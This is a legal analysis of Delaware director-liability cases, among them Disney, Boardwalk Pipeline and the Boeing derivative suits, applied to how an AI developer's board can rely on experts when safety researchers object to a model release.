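The court concluded that the committee had known roughly how large the severance could be, although no single document gave the total. It said a model committee would have obtained a spreadsheet showing the cost of dismissing Ovitz in each year of the contract, had someone explain it, and attached it to the minutes. Disney's committee fell well short of this, but the court did not consider that gross negligence. An AI developer's board could follow the same advice by attaching the researchers' objection and the executives' reply to its minutes.

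Section 141(e) protected the committee's reliance on Crystal, even though two members, Sidney Poitier and Ignacio Lozano, had heard his analysis only from their colleagues. The Court of Chancery found nothing in the analysis that should have made the committee question it. A board whose advisers disagree may not be able to say the same, because an objection from qualified researchers can be a good reason to question what the executives say.

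The record also contains two small disagreements among Disney's advisers. In one, in August 1995, Crystal objected to a draft term guaranteeing Ovitz $50 million from his options, which he thought would give Ovitz a high return at low risk. The committee's chairman, Irwin Russell, told him that he had misunderstood how the guarantee worked, and Crystal revised his letter. Poitier and Lozano never received the original letter, but the Delaware Supreme Court saw nothing wrong with this because the objection had rested on a mistake and the two men were told what the corrected letter said.

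The other disagreement was closer to the one at Trans Union. Disney's general counsel, Sanford Litvack, and its finance chief, Stephen Bollenbach, were unhappy about the hiring and told Eisner that they would not report to Ovitz. Eisner let them keep reporting to him instead. When the board met to elect Ovitz, nobody told it how the two men had first reacted, yet the court held that the directors had been fully informed. It treated the objection as personal and resolved by the reporting arrangement. The trial judge had also doubted the two men's stated reasons, noting that Litvack had wanted the job himself.

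A board probably does not need to hear about an objection that someone has properly answered. If a safety researcher says that the tests missed a danger, then withdraws the objection after seeing further results, the directors lose little by not knowing. But if the researcher goes quiet because an executive threatened to disband the team, the objection remains unanswered, and the executive cannot use the Disney ruling to excuse keeping it from the board.

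### Three kinds of misconduct

The Disney plaintiffs also argued that directors act in bad faith whenever they make an important decision without enough information. The court rejected this argument and explained what bad faith means, which earlier decisions had left vague.

The court distinguished three kinds of conduct. Directors act in bad faith if they intend to harm the company, but not if they are only grossly negligent. The court reasoned that treating gross negligence as bad faith would make exculpation clauses useless and prevent companies from reimbursing directors for what a careless decision costs them. The third kind, conscious disregard of one's responsibilities, falls between these two, and the court held that it is also bad faith. It gave three examples: acting for some purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and deliberately failing to act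 when one knows one must.

An earlier ruling in the same case had described conscious disregard as a "we don't care about the risks" attitude, and the Supreme Court thought this meant the same thing. In a dispute over a release, directors do care about the risks if they accept that some danger remains and judge that the safeguards have made it small enough. A director who says it makes no difference whether the researchers are right, because the launch date is fixed, is close to bad faith.

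### When the expert is simply wrong

Crystal's advice was incomplete, but in a later case the directors won even though the advice they received was legally wrong. DAVA Pharmaceuticals, a generic drug maker, agreed in 2014 to a merger worth up to $600 million. Its longtime law firm, Dechert, suggested collecting the stockholders' consent in writing and drafted the notice for anyone who did not sign. Only one stockholder, a family trust with about 0.27% of the shares, did not. The trust had to choose between accepting the merger price and asking a court to value its shares, but the notice contained none of the financial information that Delaware law required for that choice.

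Bouchard (2018), in *The Cirillo Family Trust v. Moezinia*, called Dechert's advice "seriously flawed" but gave judgment for DAVA's three directors without a trial. The directors had never discussed the notice with one another. Two of them left it to the third, the company's general counsel Lewis Tepper, who left it to Dechert. Bouchard found this perfectly sensible. Dechert had represented DAVA since its founding and had a strong reputation, and the directors had no reason to think it incompetent. Bouchard held that they had not acted in bad faith, and that section 141(e) was a separate ground for dismissing the claim.

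At Dechert, the partner in charge noticed that the draft notice did not describe the terms of the merger, and asked an associate to check how other companies' notices dealt with them. The associate replied that most attached the merger agreement. The partner remarked that they didn't mention the price, and the firm sent the notice without the missing information. There is no sign that the directors heard about this exchange. If the partner had told Tepper that the notice might be inadequate, Tepper would have found it harder to say that he had no reason to question the advice.

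The ruling therefore helps directors most when experts don't tell the board about their doubts. If a testing laboratory's staff disagree in private and the laboratory sends the board a confident report, the directors can rely on the report much as DAVA's directors relied on Dechert. Directors who have read their own researchers' objection know more than DAVA's directors did, so they need a reason for preferring the other advice.

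### A director who could judge the advice himself

A director can also have reason to doubt an expert without a warning from anyone else. Emerging Communications owned the telephone company of the US Virgin Islands. In 1998 its chairman, Jeffrey Prosser, who already controlled 52% of the shares, bought the rest for $10.25 each. A committee of directors had negotiated the price with him, and their financial adviser, Houlihan Lokey, had concluded that it was fair. Neither knew that Prosser was withholding newer, much more optimistic forecasts. *In re Emerging Communications, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (Jacobs, 2004) put the fair value at $38.05 a share. Jacobs, the judge in that case, wrote the Disney opinion two years later.

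One director, Salvatore Muoio, ran an investment firm and had spent years analyzing communications companies. He admitted that $10.25 was at the low end of any fair value, and he had told the committee's chairman that the committee might be able to get as much as $20. He then voted for the sale without objecting.

Emerging's charter had an exculpation clause, so Muoio would have owed nothing for mere carelessness. Jacobs held, "albeit with reluctance", that Muoio's conduct was worse than careless, because he either knew that the price was unfair or had strong reasons to believe it, and should have urged the board to reject it and voted against it himself. Most of the other directors could plausibly say that they had trusted Houlihan's opinion, but Muoio, with his knowledge, could not. Jacobs held him "similarly liable" to a director who had helped Prosser arrange the purchase and whose breach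 he classed as one of loyalty, good faith or both, which the clause did not excuse.

Muoio's expertise counted against him, and so did Jacobs's finding that he was not independent of Prosser. He had earned hundreds of thousands of dollars from consulting work and had sought up to $2 million more for advising the company on an acquisition. An equally expert director without such ties might have had an easier time persuading the court that he had voted honestly.

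### AI scientists as directors

The Emerging ruling matters to any AI developer with scientists on its board, as OpenAI has. Suppose one director is a professor of machine learning. She reads the safety researchers' objection and agrees with it, but votes to release the model because the executives have vouched for it. Unlike her colleagues, she can't say that she trusted the executives on a subject she did not understand, because she understood it and did not believe them.

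Muoio was held liable because he voted for a price that he had reason to think was unfair. His case doesn't mean that scientists are safer staying off boards or that they must always side with the researchers. If the professor studies the objection and concludes that it is mistaken, she is probably in a stronger position than the other directors, because she can explain why she rejected it. If she is unsure, she can ask for another test before she votes.

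A director's expertise also has to fit the question. Two of DAVA's three directors had trained as lawyers, but neither specialized in Delaware merger law, and Bouchard allowed both to rely on Dechert. A director who designs computer chips may likewise know no more than a banker about whether a model could help someone culture a virus.

An expert director who doubts a deal is safer arguing against it and voting no, as Jacobs said Muoio should have done, than keeping quiet and voting yes. Jacobs used Muoio's own remarks about the price against him, so the ruling might lead other expert directors to keep their doubts to themselves. But a plaintiff may still find those doubts later in an email or draw them out under questioning.

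### Advisers with a stake in the outcome

Advisers, like directors, may have a financial interest in the decision. The Canadian bank RBC advised the ambulance company Rural/Metro on its sale in 2011. According to *In re Rural Metro Corp. S'holders Litig*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Potter Anderson, the Court of Chancery found that RBC had concealed a conflict of interest and given the board false and misleading information. The court held the bank liable for aiding and abetting the directors' breaches of duty. The company's exculpation clause did not protect RBC because such clauses cover directors, not their advisers.

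The directors had already settled, but Vice Chancellor Laster (2014), in *In re Rural Metro Corporation Stockholders Litigation*, still had to decide whether they had breached their duties, because RBC could be liable for aiding a breach only if there had been one, and he found that there had. According to Atkins's *Reliance by Directors* (2014), the opinion found that the board received information about the company's value too late to consider it properly and did not do enough to find out about RBC's fees, relationships and possible conflicts. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Finds Duty of Loyalty Breach By Director-Representative* (2014) reports that Laster, in a later ruling on damages, found that several directors had also breached their duty of loyalty.

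Directors are therefore not automatically protected when an adviser misleads them. They should find out what the adviser stands to gain. In the DAVA opinion, Bouchard quotes an article by Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, which says that directors can ordinarily rely on management but must look for independent advice once their usual adviser has a conflict of interest. Strine was writing about corporate deals, but the point also applies to a model release if the executives recommending it will receive large bonuses at launch. The safety researchers may be the most independent advisers within the company, though they may also own shares or have staked their reputations on the warning.

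An adviser's stake can also make advice more believable, if the advice goes against it. Disney's general counsel, Litvack, repeatedly told Eisner that the company had no grounds to refuse to pay Ovitz. Litvack disliked Ovitz, and the trial judge thought Litvack would have tried almost anything to avoid the payment if he had seen a way. The judge therefore found his testimony especially persuasive. An executive who recommends delaying the release, even though they will lose a bonus if it is late, deserves to be taken just as seriously.

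### What "fully protected" means

Nobody in the Rural/Metro case was relying on section 141(e), but Laster discussed it in footnote 13 of his opinion. He wrote that directors who follow an unreasonable process, or reach an unreasonable result, because they relied on experts "could be found to have breached their fiduciary duties" and yet be "fully protected" by the statute against liability.

Atkins, a partner at the law firm Skadden, objects that this is much less than full protection. Directors care about their reputations as well as their money. He argues that if they choose an expert carefully and follow the advice in good faith, a court shouldn't rule that they breached their duties because the expert was incompetent or dishonest. He accepts that Rural/Metro was not such a case, since the court found fault with the directors' own conduct.

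Atkins admits that under his proposal, if the directors committed no breach, a dishonest bank could argue that it had nothing to aid and abet, and a court might lack grounds for stopping a bad deal. He suggests that courts could test the transaction separately from the directors' conduct, and that Delaware could create a new claim against advisers who act on a hidden interest. Until those changes happen, Laster's reading has the practical advantage of letting a court step in without making honest directors pay.

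The dispute would probably not matter much to a board that releases an AI model. Laster was asking whether the directors acted reasonably, which is a stricter test than the business judgment rule. Delaware courts use stricter tests mainly when a board sells control of the company, resists a takeover or interferes with stockholders' votes, and a release is ordinarily none of these. Under the business judgment rule, a court does not ask whether the release was reasonable, so directors who properly informed themselves and relied on their advisers in good faith should not be in breach to begin with.

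### Directors with a stake of their own

Section 141(e) does not expressly exclude directors who have a personal interest in the decision, but the Court of Chancery has refused to treat reliance on experts as a complete defense for them. Uebler thinks this refusal is a mistake.

He discusses two cases. In *Boyer v. Wilmington Materials* (1999), two directors gained from a sale of the company's assets for less than they were worth. They cited a lawyer's advice that the sale was fair. The court said they could not rely on the advice as a defense, partly because the lawyer had not been acting for the company. In *Valeant v. Jerney* (2007), the directors of a drug company had voted themselves cash bonuses. One of them, Adam Jerney, said he had relied on a firm of pay consultants. The court ordered him to return his whole $3 million bonus with interest and held him liable for further damages.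 It reasoned that accepting his defense would let hired experts decide whether a transaction was fair, which is the court's job.

Uebler argues that the court has added a condition that is not in the statute. He would protect interested directors if they relied on the expert reasonably and in good faith, and if the unfairness came from the expert's advice. Otherwise, he says, honest directors are liable for the mistakes of experts they had good reason to trust.

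Although the wording of the statute supports Uebler, the facts of the two cases support the court's position. Directors who want a bonus can usually find a consultant to approve it, and a judge would struggle to tell whether they relied on the advice honestly or chose the consultant to get the answer they wanted. The court still counts reliance on independent experts in these cases as evidence that the directors dealt fairly with the company.

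Suppose most of an AI developer's directors would personally collect large payments if a model launched by the end of the year. If they had to prove the release was fair to the company, a favorable report from a testing laboratory would help, but under the Court of Chancery's present approach it would not be a complete defense. The judge would probably want to know why the directors had preferred the report to their own researchers' warning.

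## Boardwalk Pipeline: a second law firm asked whether to trust the first

DAVA's directors relied on one law firm and never heard about its doubts. When the conglomerate Loews bought out the other investors in its gas pipeline business in 2018, the people who made the decision had opinions from two firms. Baker Botts advised that the conditions for a buyout had been met, and Skadden advised that it would be reasonable to accept that opinion. A trial judge found that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith and awarded the investors almost $690 million. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award because of Skadden's opinion, but it was applying a contract that gave the decision-makers much more protection than section 141(e) gives directors.

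### The right to buy out the other investors

In 2005 Loews put three pipelines into a partnership called Boardwalk and sold part of it to the public. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which sets the maximum rates that pipelines can charge, had just made partnerships attractive by letting them count income tax among their costs even though they paid none themselves. Loews worried that FERC would reverse this policy. The partnership agreement therefore gave Boardwalk's general partner, which Loews controlled, a right to buy out the public investors.

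Seitz (2022), in *Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP v. Bandera Master Fund LP*, sets out the conditions for the purchase. The general partner first needed a lawyer's written opinion that Boardwalk's tax status had, or was reasonably likely to have, "a material adverse effect on the maximum applicable rate" it could charge customers. The opinion also had to be "acceptable to the General Partner". The price was the average market price over the previous 180 trading days, so a falling market made the purchase cheaper. The general partner owed the investors no fiduciary duty in deciding whether to buy.

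In March 2018 FERC announced that partnerships would lose the tax allowance. It had not decided how to treat taxes that pipelines had deferred, and their treatment could offset the loss. The industry lobbied hard against the change.

### How Baker Botts came to give its opinion

The next day Loews's general counsel, Marc Alpert, asked Michael Rosenwasser of Baker Botts whether the firm could give the opinion. Rosenwasser had drafted the buyout clause in 2005, while at another firm.

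Several people who understood pipeline rates doubted that Boardwalk's would fall, according to *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (Traynor, 2025), a later Delaware Supreme Court ruling. Boardwalk's own head of rates, Ben Johnson, thought its pipelines were largely protected, partly because most customers paid negotiated or discounted prices. FERC's maximum rates also change only after a formal proceeding called a rate case, which considers all of a pipeline's costs together. Greg Wagner, the FERC specialist at Baker Botts, told Loews that the new policy wasn't final and probably wouldn't affect Boardwalk's rates. Moments later, Alpert called Rosenwasser, who reassured him that "we're already there".

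Rosenwasser reasoned that a pipeline's maximum rates depend on its costs, which include the tax allowance, so removing the allowance would lower the rates. This reasoning left out the deferred taxes and the likelihood of a rate case. Johnson supplied a model in which the maximum rates of the three pipelines fell by about 12%, 12% and 16%, and wrote that it would "get us where we need to go". Barry Sullivan, an outside expert hired by Baker Botts, considered such figures meaningless because FERC does not set rates by changing one cost and ignoring the rest.

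Rosenwasser sent Loews a preliminary opinion in April. At about the same time, Boardwalk told FERC that it "cannot correctly assess the impact" of the policy until FERC decided about the deferred taxes. Baker Botts delivered the final opinion on June 29, and it was substantially the same as the preliminary one.

### What Loews asked Skadden

Alpert hired Skadden on Rosenwasser's recommendation. He wanted to know who should decide, on the general partner's behalf, whether the Baker Botts opinion was acceptable, and whether that decision-maker could reasonably accept it.

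Two boards in the chain of companies above Boardwalk could plausibly have made the decision. One had eight directors, four of them independent of Loews. The other had three directors, Kenneth Siegel, Peter Keegan and Jane Wang, all Loews insiders. Skadden advised that the three insiders could decide.

Skadden concluded only that accepting the Baker Botts opinion "would be within the reasonable judgment" of the board. It never gave an opinion on whether Boardwalk's rates would suffer, and its presentation to the three directors stated that nobody had asked it to do that analysis.

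Skadden's lawyers had been less comfortable in private. Mike Naeve, a partner and former FERC commissioner, told Baker Botts that the likelihood of a rate case mattered. He wrote to a colleague that in Baker Botts's place he would rather wait for FERC to respond to the industry's comments. Skadden lawyers also thought an 11% fall in rates was probably too small to count as a material adverse effect. Alpert grew angry when the firm's lead partner refused to support a finding of such an effect.

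Rosenwasser then tried a third firm, Richards Layton. He told the firm that the three percentages were falls in revenue, although they came from a calculation of costs. A partner there replied that he would have a hard time calling a permanent fall of 12% immaterial.

The three directors accepted the Baker Botts opinion on June 29, and the purchase closed on July 18 for about $1.5 billion. Within a day FERC announced its final rules, which were so favorable on deferred taxes that Boardwalk did not have to lower its maximum rates.

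### What the three directors knew

Siegel knew a good deal because he had helped lead the work on the Baker Botts opinion. Wang had helped prepare for the purchase, and Seitz thought the evidence showed at most that she knew of "a degree of uncertainty" about the effect of FERC's policy. The trial judge made no findings about what Keegan knew. Skadden told all three in its presentation that Boardwalk was trying to persuade FERC to change the policy, and argued that it was reasonable to assume the policy would stay in place.

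It is much less clear whether Wang or Keegan knew that specialists had objected. Sullivan told Loews on a call that a rate case was unlikely, but Traynor does not list who took part. Neither Traynor nor Seitz describes anyone telling the two directors what Wagner had said or that Naeve would have waited. Both firms' written advice to the board was favorable. Boardwalk is therefore about disagreement among advisers that the formal opinions did not show, rather than about directors choosing between two contrary reports.

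### The trial judge's findings

Bandera, a New York hedge fund, led the investors' lawsuit. After a four-day trial, Laster (2021), in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, found that Baker Botts had produced a "contrived" opinion. Its lawyers had knowingly made unrealistic assumptions and reasoned toward the result their client wanted. Laster concluded that the general partner had broken the partnership agreement by buying out the investors without a genuine opinion. He also held that the wrong board had accepted the opinion. The agreements were ambiguous about who should decide, so he interpreted them in the investors' favor and gave the decision to the board with independent members.

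The general partner argued that it had relied on its lawyers. Laster ruled that it could not rely on an opinion its own side had helped contrive, and that it could not obtain a second opinion to "whitewash" the first. He ordered it to pay $689,827,343.38 plus interest. Bloomberg Law's *Loews Corp. Owes $690 Million in Suit Over Pipeline Gamesmanship* reports that he called this figure conservative and said the investors' own method would have produced more than $900 million.

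### Why reliance on Skadden decided the appeal

In December 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award without deciding whether Baker Botts had acted in good faith. Seitz wrote for three of the five judges.

1. The right board had made the decision. One of the agreements defined an opinion of counsel as one acceptable to the company that Siegel, Keegan and Wang directed.
2. Only that board's state of mind counted. Laster had attributed the knowledge of Loews's executives and of Baker Botts to the general partner. Seitz held that the test was what the directors who approved the purchase knew and intended, and that if they differed, the majority's state of mind decided the matter.
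3. The board had reasonably relied on Skadden. The firm had used specialists in FERC policy and Delaware law, knew Baker Botts's assumptions and models, and had explained its conclusions in detail. The investors' lawyers conceded that Skadden had not acted in bad faith. Seitz saw nothing wrong with "an opinion about an opinion", because the board's task was to decide whether to accept the first one.
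4. That reliance settled the question of good faith. Under the partnership agreement, anything the general partner did in reliance on suitable expert advice was "conclusively presumed" to be in good faith. No evidence could rebut this.
5. Another clause freed the general partner from damages unless it had acted in bad faith or committed fraud, willful misconduct or a knowing crime. It therefore owed nothing.

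Seitz added that the result would have been the same without the presumption, because the evidence did not show bad faith or willful misconduct by two of the three directors.

The other two judges agreed with the result but thought the court should have cleared Baker Botts. Justice Valihura noted that the investors' own FERC expert had accepted several of the firm's assumptions as reasonable. The investors' representative had even called Loews's reading of the clause "a winning argument in court". Justice Valihura also worried about using lawyers' drafts and internal emails to prove bad faith, since professionals need to be able to argue before they settle on their advice. Safety researchers need the same freedom, and a worried first draft followed by a calmer final report may only mean that someone ran another test.

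### The later rulings

The Court of Chancery read the 2022 decision to mean that the general partner had not breached the agreement at all, and in 2024 it dismissed the investors' remaining claims. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court held, three to two, that this was a misreading. Writing for the majority, Traynor upheld Laster's findings about Baker Botts and concluded that the purchase had breached the agreement.

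Loews's side argued that the first opinion need not be in good faith as long as a second firm found it acceptable. Traynor called this "an unacceptable end run" around an earlier ruling that lawyers must give such opinions in good faith. The opinion requirement protected the investors, and it would be worthless if a bad-faith opinion could count because a second firm accepted it without examining whether it was right.

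In January, the Delaware Supreme Court issued an order in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026) that left its 2022 ruling in place, so the general partner still owed no damages. But the order revived the investors' claims that Loews had wrongfully interfered with the partnership agreement and that the purchase had unjustly enriched Loews. The court sent both claims back to the Court of Chancery.

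Skadden's opinion protected the general partner from having to pay, but it did not make the purchase lawful. The outcome resembles Laster's reading of section 141(e) in Rural/Metro, that directors could breach their duties and still be protected from liability.

### Why a corporation's directors have less protection

Boardwalk's agreement treated reliance on an expert as conclusive proof of good faith. Once that presumption applied, evidence that directors knew their adviser had started from the desired answer could not rebut it. The same evidence could decide a case against a corporation's directors, because section 141(e) protects them only if they relied in good faith, which a plaintiff can try to disprove.

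An AI developer organized as a corporation probably could not copy Boardwalk's clause. Delaware lets limited partnerships remove their managers' fiduciary duties, leaving little more than an implied promise of good faith and fair dealing. Corporations have much less freedom. In *Totta*, the court reviewed the directors' conduct even though a charter clause made the board's good-faith decisions conclusive.

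A corporation's directors must also each qualify for protection individually. The Boardwalk investors sought to recover from the general partner, so what Siegel knew did not matter unless another director shared his state of mind. If stockholders sued a corporation's directors personally, a director in Siegel's position might be liable alone. His colleagues who had seen only the finished opinions would have a defense much like that of DAVA's directors.

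### Collecting opinions until one says yes

Suppose an AI developer's researchers say a model is unsafe, and an outside laboratory agrees. The board hires a second laboratory, which also objects, and then a third, which approves the release. The directors vote to release the model and cite the third report.

Section 141(e) does not limit how many opinions a board may seek, and the third laboratory may be right. But one of the six things a plaintiff can show under the Disney case is that the directors did not rely on their expert in good faith, and two rejected reports would help show that. A judge could infer that the directors had already decided to release the model and only wanted a document to justify it. The directors would then lose the protection of both section 141(e) and the exculpation clause. Traynor's ruling somewhat supports this view, although he was interpreting a contract,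 not the statute.

A board may hire a third adviser because it honestly can't tell which of the first two to believe, or because it wants a more favorable opinion. In both cases it has paid for several opinions and followed the last, so a court would have to look at how the directors obtained that opinion to tell which happened.

A court would probably ask first who chose the new adviser. Rosenwasser recommended the firm that would review his own work, and Skadden already had a relationship with Loews. Neither fact proves bad faith, but a safety review has the same weakness when the head of product picks the laboratory that will check their own claims. The choice looks better if directors with no stake in the launch make it, or if the researchers who object have agreed to it.

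The wording of the question may be even more revealing. Skadden advised on whether it would be reasonable to accept another firm's opinion, and an adviser can honestly say yes while believing the opinion is wrong. A board trying to settle a disagreement would ask about the disputed point, such as whether the model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. If a board narrows the question each time it gets an unwelcome answer, a court would have good reason to suspect that the board is looking for someone to approve what it already wants to do.

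The adviser also needs the right facts. Richards Layton gave its view of a 12% fall in revenue, which was not what the model had calculated. If directors know that a laboratory tested an older version of the model, or never received the researchers' results, they can't honestly treat the laboratory's approval as an answer to the researchers' objection.

Finally, a court would want to know whether the board told the new adviser about the earlier opinions. An adviser who has read them can explain where they went wrong, which gives the directors a reason to prefer the new advice. Skadden had studied the Baker Botts opinion closely, and Seitz counted that in favor of relying on Skadden. An adviser who doesn't know that two others refused can't give the board such a reason. Hiding the refusals also suggests that the directors feared a third refusal.

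Sometimes executives go from expert to expert until one approves, and the board sees only the last report. Directors who don't know about the earlier refusals can still rely on that report in good faith. If they learn before the vote that two laboratories refused to approve the release, and don't ask why, it will be much harder for them to claim that they relied on the third in good faith.

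## Boeing: managers' assurances, safety warnings and two opposite rulings

The directors in the earlier cases had voted for a sale, an employment contract or a buyout. Boeing's stockholders instead sued their directors mainly for failing to act on safety problems. Judge Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery ruled on two such suits. In 2021 she let a claim over two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX go ahead, and in August 2026 she dismissed a claim over a panel that blew off another 737 in flight. Managers had reassured the directors both times, but by the time of the panel accident the board had a system for hearing about safety.

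Both suits made oversight claims, which require bad faith. These claims matter to an AI developer because warnings continue after a release, when the directors may have nothing to vote on.

### The risks a board must monitor

The 2021 ruling followed *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a stockholder's suit against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) recounts that a listeria outbreak in the company's products sickened many people and killed three. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it.

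In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) relied on gaps in the board's papers, which showed no food-safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety, and no rule that managers must bring problems to the board. Managers had received worrying reports about contamination, but the minutes did not mention them. Blue Bell's directors replied that the company had met food-safety regulations and that managers had kept them informed about operations in general. Strine answered that neither was a system for the board itself to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

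Directors have wide discretion over what kind of system to set up, but they must at least try to set up a reasonable one.

The dangers of an AI developer's models are very likely risks of this kind. Matera argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that AI can become critical even for a bank or health-care company that uses it only to check its own legal compliance.

### Boeing's board and the first crash

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, new software pushed the plane's nose down because a sensor gave false readings.

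In *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig*, Zurn (2021) found that the complaint described gaps in safety oversight like Blue Bell's. According to the complaint, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. No rule required managers to report on it, and they did so only occasionally, mostly with favorable information.

The directors' conduct after the first crash is most relevant to conflicting advice. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured them that the 737 MAX was safe, while newspapers reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the new software. The board first discussed the crash more than three weeks after it happened, in an optional telephone call. In February 2019 the directors considered their own investigation but postponed it until regulators had finished theirs, and the second plane crashed the next month.

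Zurn held that the Lion Air crash was a red flag and that the complaint supported an inference that the directors had ignored it in bad faith. Directors can sometimes believe a chief executive about safety, but Boeing's directors had no regular source of information against which to check Muilenburg's assurance, and they postponed the investigation that could have helped them check it.

The stockholders also had to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Some of the evidence came from interviews that David Calhoun, a director who later became chief executive, gave after the second crash. He said the board had met quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes. The board's papers indicated otherwise, and Zurn inferred that the directors knew what they should have done. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery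 Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that she had ruled on a partial record, without complete transcripts of what Calhoun had said.

Section 141(e) would have given the directors little protection at this stage, because it covers only good-faith reliance. They might still have proved at trial that they honestly believed Muilenburg.

### A settlement built around insurance

In November 2021, the parties settled before trial for a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing and a set of reforms. Joel Friedlander, a lawyer for the pension funds leading the suit, explained their reasoning at a hearing recorded in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022).

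Friedlander thought it would be very difficult to prove that any director had, in bad faith, failed to set up a safety system early enough to prevent the first crash. The claim about the months between the crashes was stronger but worth less. Boeing put its losses from grounding the fleet at more than $20 billion, and it would have suffered many of those losses even if the board had grounded the planes after the first crash. The funds could plausibly blame the directors only for the extra losses caused by waiting.

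Even that cost would probably have exceeded the $550 million of insurance covering the directors and officers, about half of which Boeing itself could also draw on. The funds expected the board to appoint a special committee to take over the lawsuit, which would have paused the case while legal costs used up the coverage. They could also have demanded money from individual directors, but Friedlander said the insurers would then not have funded a settlement, so he tried to get as much as possible from the insurance. Even directors accused of bad faith may therefore pay nothing themselves.

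The reforms included

- a board committee on aerospace safety,
- a safety organization within the company that reports to this committee and to the chief engineer,
- at least three directors with knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and
- different people as chief executive and chair of the board.

These reforms later became a large part of the directors' defense in the second case.

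### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, describes how it happened. Boeing's supplier Spirit had delivered the plane's body with faulty rivets. To replace them, workers at a Boeing factory removed four bolts and opened the plug, then closed it without putting the bolts back. None of the workers had experience opening or closing door plugs. They made no record of removing the bolts, and nobody inspected the work.

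The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then identified 97 alleged breaches of its requirements. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had broken a 2021 agreement that let it avoid prosecution over the crashes. Three pension funds brought a derivative suit against 25 current and former directors and officers.

The funds argued that a company that promises reforms and then fails again should face stiffer liability, which explains the "repeat offender" label in Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026). The defendants argued that this case was different because Boeing had since changed its managers, appointed new directors and tightened its safety procedures, according to ch-aviation's *Court drops suit against Boeing execs over B737-9 incident*.

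Zurn sided with the defendants. By then she had joined the Delaware Supreme Court, and she returned to the Court of Chancery to decide the case. The board she described discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Two committees also dealt with it:

- The Aerospace Safety Committee consisted of independent directors with relevant expertise and met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received reports on recent accidents, on risks in the factories and on a program through which employees could raise concerns confidentially. The accident reports were meant to reach directors within 24 hours where possible.
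- The Audit Committee monitored whether Boeing was complying with FAA rules and with the 2021 agreement. Each year it received a report on the main compliance risks and what managers were doing about them.

The Aerospace Safety Committee met within a day of the door-plug accident and twice more the following week. It also arranged for some members to join a factory inspection. After the Lion Air crash, the board had taken more than three weeks to hold its first call.

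Zurn found no specific facts in the complaint that supported an inference of bad faith, so the funds could not bypass the board. The funds had 30 days to appeal, and it isn't clear whether they did. The law firms that wrote about the ruling soon afterwards did not report an appeal.

### Four conditions for a red flag

The funds argued that nearly every safety update the board had received was a red flag. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the ruling requires that a red flag clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, that the directors consciously ignore it, and that it relate closely to the harm. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, divide the test into four conditions, each of which ruled out some of the warnings at Boeing.

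1. **The warning makes the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty.** Employees were wrongly certifying, or "stamping", manufacturing steps as complete. Managers told the directors about this repeatedly, along with their plans for correcting it, so Zurn saw no clear need for the board to step in.
2. **The directors actually saw it.** The Audit Committee's reports mentioned FAA investigations and formal notices. The funds said these concerned missing records of removed parts, but they did not show that the directors knew that.
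3. **It concerns misconduct similar to what caused the harm.** The directors heard about loose objects left inside planes, unapproved parts, poor control of tools and retaliation against safety inspectors. The funds did not show that any of these had contributed to the accident.
4. **It concerns more than ordinary business risk.** An inexperienced workforce, defects from suppliers and work done out of sequence are all risks of building airplanes, and directors have discretion over how to manage them.

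The second condition matters most for the missing bolts, because the workers had also failed to record removing the bolts. If the directors had known what the FAA's notices were about, the funds would have had a much better argument. Awkwardly, knowing less helped the directors here, but a board can't safely avoid details to gain this advantage, since deliberate ignorance can itself be bad faith. If the board has no system for bringing such details to its attention, stockholders can also bring the kind of claim that succeeded at first against Blue Bell.

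At an AI company, a memo reporting that a model gave accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would probably meet the first two conditions if the directors had read it. A line in a quarterly report that ranks "misuse" as a high risk would probably not meet the first. Even a claim based on the memo could fail on the third condition. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, a court might well find that a warning about chemical weapons had too little to do with the harm.

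The fourth condition may be the hardest for stockholders of an AI developer to meet. Zurn wrote that a red flag must indicate that the company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", so a grave danger might count even if no law forbids the release. But she quoted an earlier ruling's statement that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. If releasing a model would be legal but the researchers warn that it is dangerous, the directors could describe their decision as a judgment about business risk. That would be much harder if the researchers warned that the release would break a law.

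### Reports of retaliation against inspectors

The Aerospace Safety Committee saw the results of a 2022 survey of Boeing employees who inspect and certify planes on the FAA's behalf. The 2023 compliance report listed interference with their work as a risk and mentioned allegations that it had happened. Managers also told the board about new procedures against retaliation. The complaint described individual cases of alleged retaliation, but Zurn disregarded them because the funds did not claim that the board knew about them.

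Zurn treated retaliation, much like loose tools and unapproved parts, as a general risk that the funds had not connected to the missing bolts. But retaliation can also make the board's other information less reliable, because inspectors who fear punishment may stop reporting what they find. In December 2023, a month before the accident, the directors learned that employees had raised fewer concerns through the confidential program than in 2022. The drop could have meant that employees had fewer concerns or were more afraid to raise them.

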